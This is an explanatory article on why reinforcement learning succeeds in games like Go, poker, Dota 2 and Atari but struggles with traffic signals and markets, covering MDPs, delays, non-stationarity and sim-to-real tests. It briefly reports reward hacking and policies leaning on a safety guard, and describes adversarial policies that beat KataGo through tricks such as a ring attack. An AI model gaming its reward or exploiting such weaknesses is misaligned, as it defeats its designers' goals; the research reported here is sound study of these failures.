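# Reinforcement learning in traffic and markets, and why success in games does not carry over

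## What reinforcement learning assumes about its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to raise later scores, without being shown the correct move. The method became known through games, where programs trained this way defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol and the world champions of the video game Dota 2. Engineers have since tried it on traffic signals, driverless cars, taxi dispatch and stock-market orders, with more mixed results. Much of the difference comes from a few assumptions behind the mathematics about the world outside the program. Go meets these assumptions, but roads and financial markets meet them only approximately, only for a time, or not at all.

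### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the program that observes, acts and learns from reward, and everything else is the environment. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment. A driverless car's brakes are therefore part of the environment, and so is the calculation that turns a trading program's orders into a profit figure.

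Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent observes a state $S_t$ (such as the position of the pieces in a game or the speeds of nearby cars) and chooses an action $A_t$. One step later it receives a reward $R_{t+1}$, always a single number, and the environment moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A frozen policy is one that engineers train first and then deploy without further learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in *Position* that the Go and Dota 2 programs both played their famous matches with frozen policies.

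The reward must capture everything the designer wants, and it is easy to get wrong. Sutton and Barto advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program rewarded for captures may find ways to take pieces while losing the game. Earning reward in a way that defeats its purpose is called reward hacking. Chess programs can avoid this problem because the rules define a win, which can be rewarded directly. A good drive is harder to define because it balances speed against comfort and the risk of hurting somebody, and a good quarter's trading is hardly easier.

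What the agent maximises is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward ten steps further off counts for about a third as much. Games also come in episodes, and each one begins independently of how the last one finished. The board returns to its starting position after every game, but a motorway or a stock exchange never resets in this way.

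### The Markov decision process

The standard model of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, R, \gamma \rangle$ of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, the reward $R(s, a, s')$ for that step, and the discount factor. "Markov" means that, given the present state and action, what happens next does not depend on anything earlier. The state must therefore include everything about the past that still matters. A photograph of a motorway is not enough, because it does not show how fast the vehicles are moving.

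Write $v_*(s)$ for the largest expected return obtainable from state $s$. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$v_*(s) = \max_{a} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, v_*(s')\bigr]$$

The value of a state is the maximum, over the available actions, of the expected immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, so a finite number $n$ of states gives $n$ equations in $n$ unknowns, with a unique solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives an optimal policy.

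Suppose a taxi is either in the city centre or in a suburb, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. From the centre, a short fare earns 10 and leaves the taxi in the centre. A long fare earns 15 but ends in the suburb, and the taxi drives back empty. Starting from the centre, always taking short fares is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. Always taking long fares is worth about 79, because the taxi earns nothing on every second step. The optimal policy is therefore to take only short fares, even though long fares pay more per trip. If a stadium then opens in the suburb and the taxi always finds a fare of 10 on the way back, the value of always taking long fares rises to about 126. A policy fixed before the stadium opened would keep taking short fares, worth 100, and has no mechanism for detecting the change.

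Reinforcement learning's assumptions about its environment appear in its notation. The value $v_*$ is a function of the state $s$, so the agent must be able to see which state it is in. The transition probabilities $P$ have no time index, so an action taken in a given state has the same chance of leading to each next state today as it had last year. The reward $R$ has no time index either, so the same outcomes count as success after training as during it.

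Sutton and Barto write that solving the Bellman optimality equation exactly requires accurately known dynamics, enough computing power and states with the Markov property, assumptions they call "rarely true in practice". Backgammon meets all of these except the need for enough computing power. It has about 10<sup>20</sup> states, so a full solution would take thousands of years on the fastest computers available when they wrote. The backgammon program TD-Gammon got around this limit by using approximate values and played with exceptional skill, although it may well have misjudged a large share of the positions that never arise between experts.

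An agent that cannot solve the equation learns an approximate solution from experience, so it must be practical to repeat the task many times, a requirement the formula does not include. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the statistical problems, describes two common features of the areas where reinforcement learning with deep neural networks has succeeded. The agent could interact at length with the target environment or a faithful simulator of it, and the environment changed little afterwards. One widely used set of benchmark experiments gave each agent 30,000 attempts at each simulated task, as many trips as someone driving to work and back every day would make in 41 years.

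### Hidden states, late signals and shifting rules

Partial observability means that the agent receives only signals of the state. In the formal version, as Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, set it out, an observation function $O(x \mid s)$ gives the probability of observing $x$ when the true state is $s$. The same observation can then call for different actions. The best the agent can do is to hold a belief $b(s)$, a probability for each possible state, and revise it after every action $a$ and observation $x$:

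$$b'(s') \propto O(x \mid s') \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Suppose a trading program observes a run of sell orders in a market where, 10% of the time, a large institution is selling its shares in small pieces. Such a run appears in 80% of those cases and 20% of all others, so observing it raises the probability of a large hidden seller from 10% to 31%. The program receives the same data whether or not the seller is there, but buying now is a much worse idea if the seller is there. The same problem arises on a road when a parked lorry hides the pavement.

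Exact beliefs take far too much computation for a whole city or market, so engineers approximate them by feeding the agent several recent observations at once or building it around a neural network with memory. Faulty sensors are a common source of partial observability. When Dulac-Arnold and colleagues simulated such faults, a sensor that froze briefly at its last reading did less harm than one that dropped out and sent a default value, although the agent lost the same information in both cases.

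Delay comes in three forms. Under an action delay of $n$ steps, the environment at time $t$ responds to the action the agent chose at $t-n$. Under an observation delay, the agent at time $t$ sees the state at $t-n$. Under a reward delay, the reward for an action arrives $n$ steps late. Delay also enlarges the state, because pending actions help determine what happens next. In the same simulations, performance fell quickly as action or observation delays increased within a range of 20 steps. Rewards had to arrive about 100 steps late before performance dropped much, except on the hardest task, a walking humanoid. This difference is plausible because an agent can still credit a late reward to the action that earned it, whereas a car steering by an old observation is responding to a position it no longer occupies.

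In a non-stationary environment, the transition probabilities or the rewards depend on time, so $P$ becomes $P_t$ or $R$ becomes $R_t$. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) emphasizes that such a change alters which past experience is still a valid guide to action. The change may be abrupt, like a lane closure, or gradual, like the growth of traffic over a decade. It may also recur, which makes outdated experience useful again.

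Hidden state and non-stationarity are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. An agent that cannot observe roadworks sees travel times jump for no apparent reason. If the state includes whether there are roadworks, the jump becomes an ordinary transition with a fixed probability. Gazi and colleagues take this to its limit by defining the state as the entire history so far, which makes any environment satisfy the Markov condition. This solution is mostly theoretical, because no complete history ever occurs twice, and an agent that treated each one as a separate state could never learn from repeated visits. The agent still has to compress the past, and doing so can discard information it needs.

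### Four kinds of change after deployment

A policy that fits its environment at release may stop fitting it later. Behdin and colleagues distinguish four ways this happens.

| Kind of change | On the road | In a market |
|---|---|---|
| Action-induced change: the agent's own behaviour alters what it meets next | Each ride that a dispatch program assigns moves a driver, which changes the matches available afterwards | Other traders adjust to a program's orders |
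| Changing dynamics: the environment shifts for outside reasons | Snow lengthens braking distances | A central bank raises interest rates and share prices swing more widely |
| Changing goals: people redefine success | A city decides that buses should pass its signals ahead of cars | A fund lowers the loss it will tolerate |
| Novelty: situations arise that training never contained | A concert crowd fills streets that were always quiet at that hour | The price of an oil contract falls below zero, as one did in April 2020 |

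These problems need different remedies. An agent can learn to handle some outside changes, such as snow or interest-rate rises, from past records. But records made before deployment can't show how drivers or traders will react to the agent itself. Developers who simulate that reaction have to guess at it, and they can't see that a guess is wrong until real drivers or traders respond. When goals change, the physical world stays the same, but people must rewrite the reward. With novel events, the worst case is a rare and very damaging one that the agent treats as impossible.

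Behdin and colleagues conclude that an agent should keep learning after deployment if it still receives a trustworthy reward, unless it can in practice reach an optimal policy beforehand. They give checkers as an example of the exception, because an engine has provably solved the game and more learning could not raise the engine's win rate.

### The nine challenges

An earlier inventory came from researchers at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, listed nine obstacles, and Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, restated them with formal definitions:

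1. learning on the live system from few samples;
2. delays, possibly long and of unknown length, in actuators, sensors or rewards;
3. states and actions with very many dimensions;
4. limits that the system should never or rarely break;
5. partial observability, which can also look like non-stationarity or plain randomness;
6. rewards that combine several objectives or express them badly;
7. the need to produce each action quickly;
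8. learning from fixed logs of some other policy's behaviour;
9. policies that the system's operators can understand.

The list is broader than the assumptions of the MDP because it covers what a system's owners will tolerate as well as features of the environment. One item concerns limits, which engineers often enforce with a safety guard, a fixed rule that blocks or corrects a learned policy's actions. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that the policy itself must also take account of the limits, or training may produce one that relies on the guard to enforce them.

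To measure the combined effect of these difficulties, they trained two general-purpose algorithms on four simulated control tasks, first in clean conditions and then with several difficulties at once. The mildest combination delayed actions and observations by 3 steps and rewards by 10, and added a little noise, a 1% chance of a sensor fault, ten irrelevant readings and small variations in the body that the agent controlled. Each of these alone had left performance close to its best. Together they cut the better algorithm's average score from 860 to 482 at swinging up a pole, from 983 to 514 for a two-legged walker, and from 999 to 788 for a four-legged one. On the humanoid, the score fell from 934 to 103, and to about 1 under the medium combination. Neither algorithm was designed to handle these conditions, so a purpose-built method might score higher.

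In a related test, the same researchers took frozen policies that had been trained in an unaltered simulator and changed one physical property at a time, such as the length of a limb or the friction of the ground. In many cases the policy failed completely. When a policy performs worse in the real world than in the simulator it was trained in, engineers call the loss the sim-to-real gap.

### How fast an agent should forget

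An agent that keeps learning after deployment avoids some of this, but it has to decide how much weight to give old experience. Suppose a navigation program chooses between route A, which takes 20 minutes, and route B, which it correctly estimates at 25. After it has driven A 1,000 times, roadworks raise A's time to 30 minutes.

If the program averages all its experience, its estimate for A after $n$ further trips is

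$$\frac{1000 \times 20 + 30n}{1000 + n}$$

which reaches 25 only at $n = 1000$. At two trips a day that is about 500 days, longer than many roadworks last, and the accumulated loss is 5,000 minutes. Averaging is a perfectly good rule in a fixed world. Here the thousand old trips outvote the new ones.

The program can instead move the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new travel time. With a fraction of 10%, the estimate after $n$ trips is $30 - 10 \times 0.9^n$. The estimate is 24.7 minutes after six trips and 25.2 after seven, so the program switches to B after the seventh, having lost 35 minutes.

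Using a fixed fraction $\alpha$ has a drawback when travel times vary from day to day, as real ones do. If the variations are independent, averaging 1,000 trips reduces the variance to a thousandth of a single trip's, and more trips reduce it further. With a fixed fraction, the variance of the estimate settles at $\alpha/(2-\alpha)$ of a single trip's, which for 10% is about 5%, however long the program learns. If single trips have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of 2.3 minutes, while the two routes normally differ by only 5 minutes. A few slow trips will therefore occasionally push the estimate for A above 25 minutes when there are no roadworks. A fraction of 1% would reduce the remaining variance to 0.5%, but the program would then need 69 trips to detect real roadworks. The right fraction depends on how often the road changes,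 which is not known in advance.

Once the program switches to B, it collects no new times for A, so it can't learn that the switch was a mistake or that A has become faster again since the roadworks ended. To find out, it has to spend some trips on the route that looks worse. Such exploration adds a few minutes to a commute, but it can do much more harm when a program is driving a car in traffic or trading real money.

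## What made board games, poker and video games learnable

Exploration cost the famous game-playing programs almost nothing, because a bad move in training lost only one practice game out of millions. Cheap practice is one of five properties of games that explanations of these successes often run together:

- Finite: the game has a limited number of possible states.
- Deterministic: the same action in the same state always has the same result.
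- Fully visible: the player can see the whole state.
- Fixed in its rules: the game works the same way after training as during it.
- Cheap to replay exactly: developers can run the real game, not an imitation of it, as often as they like.

Programs have reached expert level in games that lack several of these.

| Game | Finite | Deterministic | Fully visible | Fixed rules | Cheap to replay exactly |
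|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backgammon | Yes | No (dice) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poker | Yes | No (shuffled deck) | No (opponents' cards) | Yes | Yes |
| Atari games in an emulator | Yes | Yes, at first | Nearly | Yes | Yes |
| Dota 2 | Yes | No | No (most of the map) | No (regular updates) | Yes, with a large computing budget |

Two columns hold in every row, but one of them, finiteness, explains little about why these games were learnable. Chess has about 10<sup>47</sup> states and shogi (Japanese chess) about 10<sup>71</sup>, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) gives about 10<sup>172</sup> for Go. As in backgammon, a strong program has to judge positions it has never encountered, just as it would if there were infinitely many.

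### AlphaZero and the exact simulator

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned chess, shogi and Go, which have all five properties. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it learned them without human games. Its neural network takes a position $s$ and outputs move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ and an estimate $v$ of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network starts with random weights, so both outputs are useless at first.

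To choose a move, the program searches. It runs 800 simulations from the current position, and each one walks down a tree of positions already examined, adds a new position and evaluates it with the network. The program then uses that evaluation to update the average value of every move on the path. At each branch the simulation follows the move with the highest score. DeepMind's later program MuZero uses a similar search, for which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give a formula that simplifies to

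$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ counts how often the search has tried it, and $c$ is about 1.25. Suppose a position has two moves, and the network gives them equal probability. The search has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.55, and move B 20 times, with an average of 0.50. A scores 0.63 and B scores 0.80, so the next simulation tries B. The formula gives higher scores to moves that look good or that the search has tried less often.

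After 800 simulations, the share of visits that each move received forms a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. These are usually better than the network's own, because the search has examined what follows each move. AlphaZero picks moves for both players in this way until the game ends, and the rules then supply the result $z$. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c'\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

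The first term moves the predicted result towards the actual one, and the second moves the network's probabilities towards those of the search. The third keeps the weights $\theta$ small. A better network makes the next search stronger, which in turn gives the network better targets.

The cycle needs an enormous number of games. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours and 21 million games of Go in 34 hours, using 5,000 specialised processors to generate them. A person playing ten games of chess a day would need about 12,000 years to play as many. After training, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, and lost none.

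The search also needs a perfect simulator. AlphaZero used the rules of the game to list the legal moves, work out the position after each imagined move, and recognise and score a finished game. It could return to the same position 800 times and try something else, which a driver deciding whether to change lanes cannot do.

The full state of a chess game includes more than the positions of the pieces. It also includes whether a king has already moved, which rules out castling, and whether the position has occurred before, which can lead to a draw. Silver and colleagues therefore gave the network castling rights, repetition counts and the number of moves without progress, along with the positions of the pieces. They could complete the state this way because the rules specify everything that matters.

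### What MuZero removed and what it kept

MuZero replaced the simulator inside the search with a learned model. One part of its network turns recent observations, such as board positions or screen images, into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. A second part takes an internal state and a candidate action and predicts the immediate reward and the next internal state. A third predicts the move probabilities and the value. Training compares five successive steps of these predictions with the rewards, results and search probabilities from actual play. The internal state only has to support accurate predictions, so it need not reproduce the board.

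This removed all three uses of the rules within the search. MuZero's search can include illegal moves or continue past the end of a game, but MuZero learns to give illegal moves low probability and to keep predicting the same value once a game has ended. It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. The learned model still worked well when Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for ten seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training.

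Outside its search, MuZero still needed the real games, which supplied the rewards and results, and the list of legal moves at the start of each search. For its best Atari scores, it used 20 billion frames of experience per game, more than ten years of play at 60 frames per second. A version limited to 200 million frames reached a median score of 731% of a human tester's, against 2,041% for the full version. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move, which Schrittwieser and colleagues tentatively attribute to errors in the model.

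"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" presents MuZero as a possible route to real-world problems that have no perfect simulator. MuZero shows that a program can plan without being given the dynamics, but it learned them from a system that was always available, never changed and needed very little computation to query.

### Dice, hidden cards and game updates

MuZero's model predicted a single outcome for each action, which does not suit a game with dice. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2022) introduced a successor, Stochastic MuZero, which divides each step into the player's move and a chance event and learns a probability for each possible chance outcome. The search can then average over dice rolls. Stochastic MuZero matched or beat the best earlier programs in backgammon and the number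 puzzle 2048, and it kept MuZero's strength in Go. TD-Gammon had already shown that randomness alone does not prevent a program from learning a game.

Hidden cards make learning harder, and Schrittwieser and colleagues note that MuZero does not directly address games such as poker. The value of a poker position depends not only on the visible cards but also on which hands the opponent is likely to hold, and that depends on how the opponent bets with each hand. Successful poker programs therefore account for the range of possible hands.

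*Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) describes Libratus, a program that beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. Libratus computed its basic strategy by counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play related to reinforcement learning. For each decision, the method keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better each action would have done than the strategy it used. In the simplest version, it then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. If calling has a regret of 3, raising 1 and folding −2, the program next calls 75% of the time and raises 25%. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies used during self-play approaches a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average.

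Hidden information is easier to handle in poker than in markets because everyone knows which 52 cards are in the deck and how likely each deal is. A trader who wonders whether a large seller is hiding in the market has no comparable list of possibilities and their probabilities.

Dota 2 also breaks the assumption that a game stays fixed, because its publisher keeps changing it. Two teams of five fight over a map of which each sees only part. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five, the program that beat the world champions, trained for ten months while both the game and the program's design changed. To handle the changes, OpenAI's engineers built a modified network that at first computed the same outputs as the old one, for instance by giving new connections a weight of zero, and then continued training under the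 new conditions. They called this "surgery" and did it more than twenty times.

To find out what surgery saved, the team trained a fresh network on the final version, which took two months. The team estimated that repeating this after each of twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten. The fresh network also won over 98% of its games against the original, so repeated surgery may have limited the original's final strength. Each game update required more computing time, but OpenAI could run the new version immediately and generate as many matches on it as its computing budget allowed, whereas researchers have no software copy of how drivers behave after a change in traffic law.

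### Memorised sequences in Atari

Atari games became a standard test through the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs dozens of them in an emulator. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that each game began in the same state and that the same actions always led to the same outcome. A program could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of joystick movements, without responding to the screen.

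To show how far this could go, they used the Brute, an algorithm that stores the action sequences it has tried, replays the best one and occasionally inserts a random action to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison under different conditions, the Brute had outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

Their remedy, sticky actions, makes the emulator repeat the previous action with a fixed probability instead of carrying out the new one. If that probability is 25%, a memorised sequence in which the action changes 20 times has about one chance in 300 of running exactly. A program that watches the screen can correct for a late action at the next step. The average scores below are for the Brute and DQN, a neural network that learns from screen images.

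| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores barely moved. Determinism had therefore inflated some Atari results, but DQN did not depend on it. Simpler remedies work less well. If each game starts after a random pause, for example, everything after the pause is still deterministic, and methods like the Brute continue to do well. *Dopamine* (2018) introduced a software framework for such experiments and made sticky actions the default. It found that they typically lower scores, but that Rainbow, a successor to DQN, still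 scores higher than DQN.

### A robot at the joystick

Even with sticky actions, an emulated game pauses until the program chooses an action, while a physical console keeps running. In 2025 the game programmer John Carmack described a robot that his company, Keen Technologies, had built to play on an Atari 2600+, a modern version of the old console. The robot used a camera to view the screen and motors to move the joystick. The company's *UpperBound 25 talk notes* attribute much of the difficulty to latency, the time between an event on the screen and the effect of the program's response.

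Older algorithms that learn action values directly, without predicting what the game will do next, coped fairly well with added latency. Their play got worse quickly in Breakout, where the player must hit a fast ball with a paddle, and more slowly in Ms. Pac-Man. Many newer and more efficient algorithms "fall apart", according to the notes, because they make predictions as if each action took effect at once. Programming the correct delay into these algorithms recovers much of the lost performance, but Carmack regards this as avoiding the problem. The notes include no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

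For a later version of the system, described in *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) replaced the console with a small computer running the emulator. They measured a total delay of about 165 milliseconds, similar to human reaction time. The game advances ten frames during that delay, which does not include the neural network's computation time. The researchers did not vary the delay to see how scores changed.

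Their program nevertheless learned all six games they tried, in five and a half hours of play each, and improved consistently from run to run. Learning on a physical system is therefore possible without millions of replays, at least for simple games where losing a life does no harm. In a second experiment, Javed and colleagues took policies that had trained for six hours on one robot and ran them, without further learning, on another built to the same design. Scores fell in all six games. In Pong, the paddle moved towards the ball but kept narrowly missing it. In two of the games, the researchers let the program continue learning on the new robot, and its performance improved.

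The rules of Pong were identical on both machines. The difference lay in slight variations between motors and joysticks, which no rulebook describes.

### Opponents unlike the training partner

KataGo, which was also built with AlphaZero's methods, was far stronger than any human and was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Although Go has all five properties, they trained programs that beat KataGo but played so badly that amateurs could beat them.

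In ordinary self-play, both players are copies of the same improving program. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. They trained the adversary first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computing as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass early, then ended the game while ahead under the computer scoring rules. Because these wins could be dismissed as a technicality, the researchers prevented KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and trained a new adversary. This one led KataGo to leave a large ring of its own stones open to capture. It won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096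 positions per move, which already makes KataGo stronger than the best human players. At ten million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help, and it also worked against other Go programs.

The weakness persisted through self-play because copies of KataGo rarely led one another into such positions. In theory, an idealised form of self-play converges to a Nash equilibrium, as in poker, but a neural network trained on a finite sample of games is not guaranteed to. The opponent's replies are part of a player's environment, so a new opponent changes the transition probabilities even when the rules stay the same.

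From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions that show the ring attack, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this did not make the program secure. One new adversary beat the strongest network of December 2023 in 91% of games at 512 visits, using a different trick in which KataGo repeatedly gave away two stones. This attack weakens more than the ring attack does when KataGo searches longer, so the defence may have made KataGo somewhat safer. But it covered only positions that people had already found, so attackers could still look for other weaknesses.

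These attackers could query KataGo's network and practise against it without limit, which few opponents of a commercial system can do. Training cars by self-play raises the same concern, because human drivers are not copies of the program.

### Where game-playing stands in 2026

Programs now play most Atari games at or above the best reported human scores after training on hundreds of millions of frames, and researchers have turned to how quickly a program can learn something unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, presents small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of them, but when the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.5%.

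By September the foundation had reported a score of 62.7% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The model got this score with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The lower score is better for comparing models because it holds the surrounding software constant.

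Either score weakens the claim that AI can only play games whose rules it has practised millions of times. However, the games still do not advance until the player moves, and their rules do not change while the player is learning them.

### Are roads and markets "not finite state machines"?

A common slogan is that games are learnable because they are finite state machines, while roads and markets are not. A finite state machine has a limited number of states and a fixed rule that determines the next state from the current one and the latest input.

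The slogan has considerable merit if it is shorthand for a closed system with known rules. The designer of such a system can list every input it will ever receive, but nobody can do that for a road, where a mattress may fall off a lorry or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. What happens next also depends on the intentions of other drivers or traders, which no sensor records. AlphaZero's designers could consult the rules of chess to find anything missing from its view of the board, but no document lists everything a driving system would need to observe.

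Taken literally, though, the slogan describes the property that mattered least, which is having a finite number of states. Go has finitely many states, but far too many for any method that depends on listing them. Standard algorithms learned to control the simulated walkers of Dulac-Arnold and colleagues well in clean conditions, even though the walkers' joint angles vary continuously. An electronic exchange comes close to being a literal finite state machine, because its software matches whole numbers of shares at prices in fixed steps. That makes the exchange easy to simulate, but it doesn't make the people and programs that send it orders any easier to predict.

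Having a finite number of states also doesn't protect a policy from changes in its environment, as the two-state taxi example showed. Game programs could practise on the real game, and on the new version when the rules changed. Driving and trading programs have to practise either on an imitation of real conditions or in real conditions, where their mistakes can harm the public.

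## Traffic signals trained in simulation

A traffic signal is one of the easier things on a road for a program to control, because it stays in one place, has only a handful of possible actions and affects queues within a minute or two. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to signals in simulators for about two decades, and it usually beats older methods there. Far fewer have used a trained program to control a real junction.

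### A junction as a learning problem

Wang, Long and colleagues (2025), in *A Parallel Hybrid Action Space Reinforcement Learning Model*, set the problem up in a typical way. For each lane, the agent observes how many vehicles are queuing, how many are moving, and how many are in each 100-metre stretch up to 400 metres from the junction. An action is a choice of phase, meaning a set of green lights for movements that do not conflict, and of how long to hold it. Three seconds of yellow and one second of red separate one phase from the next. The reward is minus the number of queuing vehicles $q_l$, added up over all incoming lanes $L$:

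$$R = -\sum_{l \in L} q_l$$

This reward is easy to compute in a simulator, but it counts a driver who has waited ten minutes the same as one who has just stopped. An agent may therefore leave a single car waiting on a side street for a long time, because stopping a busy main road would reduce the reward more. Designers who want to prevent this can penalise waiting time instead.

In a network of junctions, each signal can have its own agent that observes only nearby traffic. When a neighbouring signal changes its timings, vehicles start to arrive in a different pattern, which affects the agent in the same way as a new opponent in a game.

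Two common simulators, SUMO and CityFlow, simulate each vehicle individually. A car-following rule sets a vehicle's speed based on its distance to the vehicle ahead. The simulators compute an hour of traffic in far less than an hour.

The gains in simulation depend heavily on which existing control method is used for comparison. At one simulated junction, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) reports 46.3% less delay than fixed-time control, which repeats the same timings, and 34.4% less than actuated control, which extends a green light while detectors register approaching vehicles. Shuvo, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Signalized Traffic Corridor Control*, used a model of a road in Coral Gables, Florida, calibrated with the city's traffic data. Their agents cut delay by 4.9%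 to 19.9% compared with a modern actuated system.

### Testing in a second simulator

Most such evaluations test a policy under the conditions it trained in. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tests policies under different conditions by training them in CityFlow and then running them in SUMO, which stands in for the real world. Its ten road networks each have 1 to 16 signals and represent parts of Tempe and Bullhead City in Arizona, Cologne and Ingolstadt in Germany, and Hangzhou in China.

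The researchers first calibrated the two simulators until a policy's average travel time differed between them by at most about 19 seconds. They then changed SUMO in 33 ways, which they grouped by the part of the Markov decision process each affects.

| Gap | What differs after deployment | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Detectors give noisy readings, fail, or cover only the last 10 to 100 metres of road | 16 |
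| Action | A requested phase starts 20 to 60 seconds late, or the signal controller refuses it | 9 |
| Transition | Vehicles accelerate and brake differently, as they do in snow or with heavy loads | 4 |
| Reward | The city weighs queues and delay differently, or also counts emissions, safety or fairness | 4 |

Researchers tested 18 remedies on two learned controllers in 3,760 runs. The controllers were DQN, the method from the Atari experiments, and PressLight, built to coordinate signals along a main road. Each controller had 200 simulated hours of initial training on each road network, and each remedy could use up to 300 more, for a maximum of 500 hours, or about two years of weekday morning rush hours.

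Every gap made the untreated policies worse. Delayed actions were the most harmful, and refused phases were among the least. Losses tended to be largest on the most congested networks. After the best available remedy, the remaining losses of DQN and PressLight were within a factor of two in 76% of combinations of network and setting. The results therefore depend more on the junction and the fault than on the learning algorithm.

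All of this took place in simulation, where Al Rafi and colleagues chose the faults and their sizes and mostly introduced them one at a time. A real street has many faults at once, in unknown proportions, along with pedestrians and lane closures, which the benchmark leaves out. Some remedies also used up to 100 hours of experience in SUMO, and gathering that experience on a street would mean experimenting on the public. The benchmark is good evidence that trained policies are fragile and a useful guide to which repairs to try first, but it doesn't measure how much performance would be lost on a real road.

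### Why delay is so harmful and so repairable

Many signals display a countdown before they change, so a new phase begins some time after the program requests it. In the benchmark, the agent decides every 10 seconds, so with a 60-second delay, six earlier decisions are still pending whenever it makes a new one.

As with any delayed action, the pending decisions are part of the state, so one solution is to give them to the agent along with the current queues $s_t$:

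$$\tilde{s}_t = (s_t, a_{t-6}, a_{t-5}, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

If the junction has 8 phases, there are $8^6 = 262{,}144$ possible sequences of six pending actions. An agent that had to distinguish 1,000 traffic situations would now have to distinguish 262 million. A neural network does not need a separate entry for each one, but it still has to learn the effects of all these sequences.

The alternative is to predict the state in which the new action will take effect. A forward model $f$ estimates the next state from the current one and the action that is about to start. The agent applies it six times, once for each pending action, and then chooses as if there were no delay:

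$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_{t-6}), \quad \dots, \quad \hat{s}_{t+6} = f(\hat{s}_{t+5}, a_{t-1}), \quad a_t = \pi(\hat{s}_{t+6})$$

The policy $\pi$ again chooses among responses to 1,000 situations. The pending actions still matter, but the forward model accounts for them, and many different sequences of actions lead to nearly the same queues.

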